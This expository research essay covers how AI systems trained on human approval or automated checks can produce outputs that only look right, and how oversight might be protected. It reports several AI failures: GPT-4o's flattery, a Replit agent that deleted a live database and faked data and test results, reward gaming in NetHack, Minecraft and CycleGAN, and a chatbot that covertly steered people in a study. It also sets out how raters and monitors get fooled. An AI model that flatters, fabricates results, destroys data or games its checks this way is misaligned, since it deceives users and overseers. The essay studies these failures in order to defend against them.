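According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press under an answer. It had also changed how the model used newer data, memories of earlier conversations and other feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed to the problem.

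OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no release check for flattery, and it decided to release the update because the numbers were favourable.

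Afterwards the company said that behaviour problems could block a model's release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

The flattery worked through social approval rather than by exploiting perception. Users read the praise correctly and some of them liked it, so larger text or more reading time would not have changed what they saw. The case resembles the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learned to encourage simulated users who rewarded encouragement, except that these users were real. The flattery was also easy to discover, because anyone who read a few answers could recognise it and post an example.

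### Outputs that only looked right

Most documented cases of false appearances in released systems involve false statements. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The answers looked as though the model had read a chart, so someone who had uploaded 30 files might not notice that one had failed to load.

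In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor building software with Replit's AI agent, reported that the agent had deleted a live database and filled another with 4,000 invented people. He also said that it had covered up faults with made-up data and false test results. An app full of plausible records looks as if it works, and Lemkin couldn't have told from the screen alone that the people didn't exist, so the problem was missing information rather than poor eyesight. His account describes one project, so it can't show how common such behaviour is or whether training on human approval caused it.

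Since October 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by "deceptive completion", using sessions with real users. This measure could show how often agents present unfinished work as finished. It would also have to distinguish a false report from a misleading screen to reveal a perceptual error.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection of cases, contains 26 accounts of AI systems, mainly research systems, that surprised their developers. Sixteen of the accounts are new and told by the researchers involved. Several of the 26 involve misleading appearances, but these usually fooled software rather than people.

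In one case, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep inside the computer game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than the researchers expected, so they examined its behaviour. The agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's automatic check recorded a success.

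A Minecraft agent found a similar fault in an interface. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The reward counted the item, but the agent could not use it. A person who glanced at the inventory would probably have believed the agent had the item, though no person was scoring the agent.

The most relevant case for human vision is CycleGAN, an image translator that researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. A plain map can't hold all the detail in a photograph, so the network learned to encode the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. The researchers noticed that a rebuilt photograph showed the black dots on a white roof, although the map had looked solid grey there.

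The case shows that ordinary training can produce changes too faint for people to notice if those changes are rewarded. But the reward came from the accuracy of the rebuilt photograph. The pattern did not make anyone like the map more, and people who thought the map looked normal were right.

### Whether a perceptual exploit would come to light

There is no publicly documented case of a released system learning a low-level visual or auditory exploit from training on human ratings, such as a texture or sound that earns approval by misleading raters' sight or hearing. The nearest case is OpenAI's simulated robot hand, a research system that relied on a coarse trick with the camera angle.

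The absence of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of exploit than others. If a coding agent regularly produced web pages whose menus looked right but didn't open, users would find out as soon as they clicked. With more than a billion people using AI, a crude visual fake that caused practical trouble would probably become known quickly, as GPT-4o's flattery did. The absence is therefore fairly good evidence that such fakes are not a common result of training on ratings.

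A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence about subtle effects than about obvious ones. Suppose that an image generator learned to add a faint texture that made people choose its pictures 52% of the time instead of 50%. The pictures would look fine, so nobody would have a reason to complain. About 4,900 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference, and large comparison sites collect far more than that. But an analyst would first have to think of measuring that texture. LMArena's correction covers only features that its operators already suspected, and the 140,000 votes it released in 2025 concern only text.

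An analyst would still need a reference judgement to tell a rater's error from a preference. Researchers had independent clues that something was wrong in two earlier cases: CycleGAN retained a detail that should have been lost, and the NetHack success rate seemed too high. Developers could look for similar clues in their training records, but Dharna and colleagues note that researchers seldom document such incidents formally and mostly pass them on as anecdotes.

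An exploit in synthetic speech would be harder still to recognise, because higher ratings for naturalness would look like the improvement that developers wanted.

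## Tests of ways to protect human judgement

Radiologists and airport screeners, like AI overseers, look through many harmless images for the few that matter. Tumours aren't designed to escape notice, so radiologists' error rates show how often trained people misjudge images when no optimiser is working against them.

### What trained inspectors miss

The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

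*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without were added to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. With only 50 cancers, the clinical figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difficulty of the images can't explain the gap, because both settings used the same ones. The radiologists may also have tried harder in a session they knew to be an experiment.

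Airport screeners showed the same pattern in a test described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They checked five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

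People also overlook things they aren't looking for, even large ones. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists (83%) missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those had looked directly at it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that the study didn't specify exactly what counted as noticing. The gorilla also had no medical significance, but in another experiment they review, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass.

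An overseer who approves a coding agent's actions has a similar task if one action in a thousand is harmful. At the clinical miss rate of 30%, the overseer would approve 3 of every 10 harmful actions. Training could make this worse by removing the common faults, because raters are less likely to catch faults when faults are rare. An overseer who works through a checklist of known faults might also miss a glaring one that isn't on the list. The comparison is imperfect because many violations by AI systems are in text or code, which an overseer can search with software. But optimisation may also favour faults that people miss, which doesn't happen with tumours.

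Rarity probably matters less when raters compare outputs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to choose the item in a display that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target. A rater who picks the better of two outputs makes a similar choice to the people in the first experiment, but an overseer who approves or rejects a single action has to answer the second question.

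### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

A majority vote can make a slight shared bias decisive. In the comparisons of slightly altered photographs, people chose the picture that artificial networks predicted about 56% of the time. Suppose 101 raters see one such pair of equally good images, and each independently has a 0.56 chance of choosing the altered one. The altered image then gets 56.6 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.56 × 0.44) = 5.0, and it gets the 51 votes needed for a majority about 89% of the time.

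| Number of raters | Majority picks the altered image, if each rater does so 52% of the time | If each rater does so 56% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 11 | 55% | 66% |
| 101 | 66% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Independence means that, for a given pair of images, one rater's choice gives no information about another's. If raters copied each other, the result would stay closer to 56%. Differences between people don't matter as long as the raters are a random sample. If 12% of people always chose the altered image and the rest guessed, a randomly chosen rater would pick it 56% of the time.

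The majority's choice also depends on how much the bias varies between pictures. If individual raters chose the altered image 62% of the time for half of the pictures and 50% of the time for the other half, the majority would choose it only about 75% of the time overall. Veerabadran and colleagues found the bias spread fairly evenly across pictures in one of their experiments, so this correction is probably small. It is less certain that raters judging quality would show the same bias.

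A reward model pools comparisons of different pairs that share a feature, so it doesn't need many votes on the same pair. A 56% preference implies a gap of 0.24 points. With 100 relevant comparisons, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the model could easily miss the gap. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 points, and the model learns the bias accurately.

Training can then turn a slight preference into a habit. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by

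e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.05, this is e^(0.24/0.05), or about 120. A generator that used to produce the altered and unaltered versions equally often would produce the altered one more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the reward model can detect the feature.

Training on majority verdicts would exaggerate the bias further. If a developer collected 101 votes on each pair and kept only the winner, the altered image would win 89% of the pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 2.1 points. The reward model would then score a faint perceptual bias as if it were a large difference in quality.

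### Longer viewing and restyled outputs

More viewing time lets a rater enlarge a picture, replay a clip or look at a part they skipped. In the experiments on small image changes, unlimited time prevented most outright misidentification but left a slight bias in people's choices. For visual search, Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at.

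Their own eye-tracking experiment suggests why. In the ordinary condition, 32 students missed 32% of rare targets. They never looked at the target on about 18% of the displays that had one, and on another 14% they looked at it but didn't report it. Longer viewing could plausibly reduce the first kind of miss but is less likely to reduce the second.

Attention may also wander however long people look. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded from a study of 60 people that rare targets are missed mainly because people's minds wander. If they are right, shorter sessions might help overseers more than longer looks at each output. Longer looks also take much more time. A million comparisons take about 1,100 hours at four seconds each and nearly 17,000 hours at a minute each.

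Re-rendering changes how an output looks or sounds while keeping what matters about it. A developer could show a robot's grasp from a random camera angle, resize and slightly blur a picture, have one standard voice read every answer aloud, or format every program the same way. If raters approve an output because of an accidental feature of its presentation, the new version shouldn't have that feature.

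The protection works only against features that the change removes. Mild processing would not reliably remove Veerabadran and colleagues' image changes, which their optimiser had already made robust to rotation, rescaling and shifting. Restyling looks more promising against the assertive tone and dense code that misled raters in the training experiments, though neither study tested it.

Restyling can also hide faults. An image model used to redraw a picture might repair a duplicated limb, and a language model used to tidy a program might correct a bug, so the rater would approve something the original system didn't produce. If developers restyle outputs during training, the policy learns to produce whatever still wins approval after restyling. A random camera angle is safer than a redrawn picture because it shows the same event from a different position without adding anything.

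### Raters with different information

Whether a second rater helps depends on why the first one made a mistake. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* separates two kinds of miss by showing people the same displays twice. Random misses happen by chance, so a person who misses 30% of targets at random would miss the same target both times in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). Deterministic misses come from the display itself and tend to recur.

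Suppose a rater misses 30% of faults, and 10% of all faults are invisible to everyone in the view provided. The rater must then miss 22% of the visible faults, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3. Two independent raters would both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22² ≈ 14% of all faults, and a hundred raters would still all miss 10%. Lowering that 10% requires a different view, such as a second camera, the simulator's record of contact or the output of a test program.

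Giving reviewers a different goal can have a similar effect. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 of the patients, while two looking for that type of lesion found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 patients. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals, because they found little evidence that screening staff for cognitive ability would select people who notice the unexpected.

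Such a system has to treat disagreement as a warning. If nine raters watch the hovering robot hand from the front and one watches from the side, a majority vote discards the verdict of the only rater who can see the fault. A developer could instead send any output that divides the groups to a slower inspection. This takes extra time for every disputed output, including those where raters only differ in taste. Someone also has to guess which extra view would expose the fault.

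### Known-answer checks

Known-answer checks insert outputs with known faults into a rater's ordinary work. They measure the false approval rate, and may also improve performance by making faults seem more common. Many countries require a similar check at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards notifies the screener that they were fictitious.

Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among 12 shapes resembling the letter L. The T appeared in a tenth of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target and immediate feedback raised the share of targets that students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a harder version with 24 shapes and two possible targets, the share found rose from 68% to 76%.

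The checks helped only with the kinds of target they contained. When people had to search for either a T or an O and every check contained a T, they got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the checks. Checks that use images with garbled text might therefore not help raters notice duplicated limbs, and nobody can make checks for an exploit they haven't yet identified.

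Earlier evidence is also mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners found no more targets with inserted checks than when two people screened each case. Since 50 checks per 250 ordinary trials add a fifth to the workload, a developer might do as well by spending part of that effort on second readings. The checks are easier to justify for measuring raters' errors, which a second reading can't do without a reference judgement.

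### Limiting how much an overseer sees at once

A more radical proposal is to show each person so little that an optimised input wouldn't fit. Paul Christiano describes it in *Universality and security amplification*, a theoretical post about people who answer questions over a text channel. He calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. Asking ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because they share all their biases and the attack works on all ten.

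The remedy is to divide a question into smaller ones until each is too simple to contain an attack. Separate people answer the pieces, and others combine the answers without seeing the whole question. Researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picked questions at random would pick Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 100 million picks has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ has about 100 bits.

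Finding an input that misleads a careful person takes very strong optimisation, so the simplest attack is presumably quite complex. Any piece simpler than that attack is safe. Testers can check part of this directly. Christiano estimates that ten people could generate 2 million questions in a year, and that choosing suspicious ones would make attacks 10 to 1,000 times easier to find than sampling at random. He therefore feels fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ questions to contain no attack, but quite unsafe relying on a set of 10³⁰.

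These limits are severe for vision. A patch of only six pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey, has 17 million possible versions, and one of 25 pixels has about 10³⁰. Patches this small would stop an optimiser from working by spreading a faint change over a whole picture. In the earlier 10,000-pixel example, changing every pixel by 0.01 moved the classifier's total by 2, but the same change within a nine-pixel patch moves it by only 9 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0018.

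The overseer loses any ability that depends on seeing the whole. Christiano gives the example of translation. If no translator may read a complete sentence, quality falls, and after enough subdivision the system might only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary. The overseer would also get worse at judging whether a picture is well composed or a voice sounds natural. Recognising objects may be more feasible. Christiano has played a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. They back each claim with simpler ones about ears, edges and angles until the judge needs to inspect only a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

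It is uncertain whether people restricted in this way could still solve hard problems together. Christiano also points out that a group of trustworthy people may behave badly as a whole. If one person describes what a user wants and another finds the action that scores highest by that description, they may exploit errors in the description without either noticing. The proposal also wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's robot hand, because dividing a flat image into patches doesn't restore the missing depth. It is best suited to stopping attacks that require a large, intricate input, and experiments have not yet shown whether a practical version exists.

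### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can train a model to produce outputs that are easier to check, instead of changing what raters see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed why this might be necessary by training a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions became more accurate but also longer, then largely unintelligible.

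OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* reports that contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The training reward didn't depend on anyone's approval, so outputs can become hard to check even when training gives no incentive to mislead.

To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in alternation:

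1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The next round trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes the provers' latest solutions, so it learns from the tricks that fooled the previous one.

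The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged solutions from the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The trained prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

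The procedure worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when verifiers had a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, and verifiers with equal power didn't become harder to fool. The researchers couldn't rule out that different settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, a checker can be much weaker than the system it checks, but there is a limit to how weak it can be.

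The results for the sneaky prover are the most relevant to exploitation. Its errors became subtler over the rounds and the contractors caught fewer of them, though this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the finding holds, wrong solutions optimised against a small model also misled people, much as images altered to fool neural networks also influenced human viewers.

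Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers. Their contractors' errors presumably came from reading and reasoning under time pressure rather than from perception. A similar game for images would need a verifier that reacts to pictures much as people do. The adversarially trained networks used by Reznik and colleagues agreed with people only about two thirds of the time, which may not be close enough.

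Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", learns to rewrite the finished solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. The solver then doesn't have to give up accuracy to be clear. As with other restyling, a rater would need some assurance that the translation matches the original solution.

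### An AI adviser during persuasion

An assistant can also warn people while they are dealing with an AI system. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people, who each had four conversations with a chatbot about hiring a candidate, giving a coding agent access to files, choosing a business strategy and investing money. In two of the conversations the chatbot secretly tried to steer the person towards a bad choice, such as the weaker candidate, and in the other two it tried to help.

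Half of the experiment's design concerned the warden, a second AI model that was older and weaker than the chatbot. The warden read the conversation and could send the person private advice after each message, but it couldn't block or change anything the chatbot wrote.

The hostile chatbot succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access and 38 for business strategy. For hiring it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

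The warden also made people more suspicious of honest chatbots, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often misclassified a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Some of the honest chatbots' extra failures did little harm, because people who refused access to a whole folder usually offered specific files instead.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Half of the conversations in the experiment were hostile. If only 100 in 10,000 were, a warden with the same effects would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the warden would be worthwhile only if at least a fifth of conversations were hostile. The threshold would be much lower for a rare but disastrous decision, such as granting an agent full access to a company's servers.

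In simulations where language models replaced people, even wardens no more capable than the model they protected reduced the hostile chatbot's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. Wardens as capable as the chatbot reduced it to 10.8%. But telling the target models to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know how much of the effect on people came from the advice and how much from the mere presence of a warning system.

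The study concerns persuasion, and its participants could read every word correctly. An adviser meant to correct perception would have to point out things the viewer missed, such as a gap between a gripper and a ball or a menu hidden at the edge of a screenshot. It could fail if it shares the viewer's errors. The obvious risk is image changes that mislead both neural networks and people, because the adviser would then confirm the viewer's mistake.

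An adviser can also add errors of its own. Two common measures of image quality gave the flawed picture a higher score in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so a rater who trusted them would do worse than one who relied on their own eyes. Visual guidance can also distract people from what it leaves out. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, surgeons steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and a displaced nerve. Software that outlined the anatomy made their steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 surgeons who used it noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who used an ordinary display.

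If training rewards the main system for outputs that its helper accepts, the system also has an incentive to exploit the helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) predicts that helper models will be vulnerable to this. It rates the risk, in what it calls subjective ratings, as high for methods that train a system against a learned reward model or an AI-assisted judge, and low to medium for tools that only audit the system. A helper whose warnings never enter the training data would therefore be safer than one whose approval counts as a reward, though it would still be exposed to an agent that deliberately looks for its weaknesses.

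### A direct test

An experiment could measure perceptual exploitation and the value of these protections together. Using simulated robot grasps, researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Produce several hundred failed grasps and as many successful ones. The optimiser may change only the camera angle, lighting, colours and playback speed, so it can't turn a failure into a success.
2. Show the failed grasps to a first group of raters, keep the presentations that win most approval, vary them and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
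3. Make a matched control for each optimised clip, starting from the same grasp and allowing the same kinds and amounts of change over as many rounds, but with shuffled ratings, so that selection is random.
4. Show both versions to fresh raters who took no part in the optimisation. Each rater sees only one version of a grasp, mixed with successful grasps in ordinary and optimised presentations.
5. Compare the false approval rates with the simulator's record as the reference judgement. Then let the same raters replay each clip slowly and, finally, see it from a second camera.

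If the first group approved the optimised failures but fresh raters did not, the optimiser would have found quirks specific to the first group's ratings. If fresh raters also approved them more often than the controls but changed their minds after a slow replay of the same view, they would have misperceived information that the original view contained. If they changed their minds only after seeing the second camera's view, the original view would have lacked that information. Ratings of the successful grasps would show any general leniency.

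The experiment is practical. If raters approved 30% of the control failures, about 350 judgements of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Testing whether a protection halves that rise would take about 2,800 judgements in each of four groups, with and without optimisation and with and without the protection, or around 93 hours of rating at 30 seconds per judgement. Raters would have to watch many more clips if failures were realistically rare. If only 2% of clips were failures, the 700 judgements for the basic comparison would require watching 35,000 clips.

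Researchers should also repeat the optimisation with each protection already in place. A protection tested only on old clips may look better than it is, because the optimiser had no chance to adapt to it. For example, a random camera angle might expose every hovering hand from the first run, but the optimiser could then find a lighting effect that makes a miss look like a grasp from any side. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, some verifiers that had already trained on several rounds of misleading solutions still failed against a newly trained prover.
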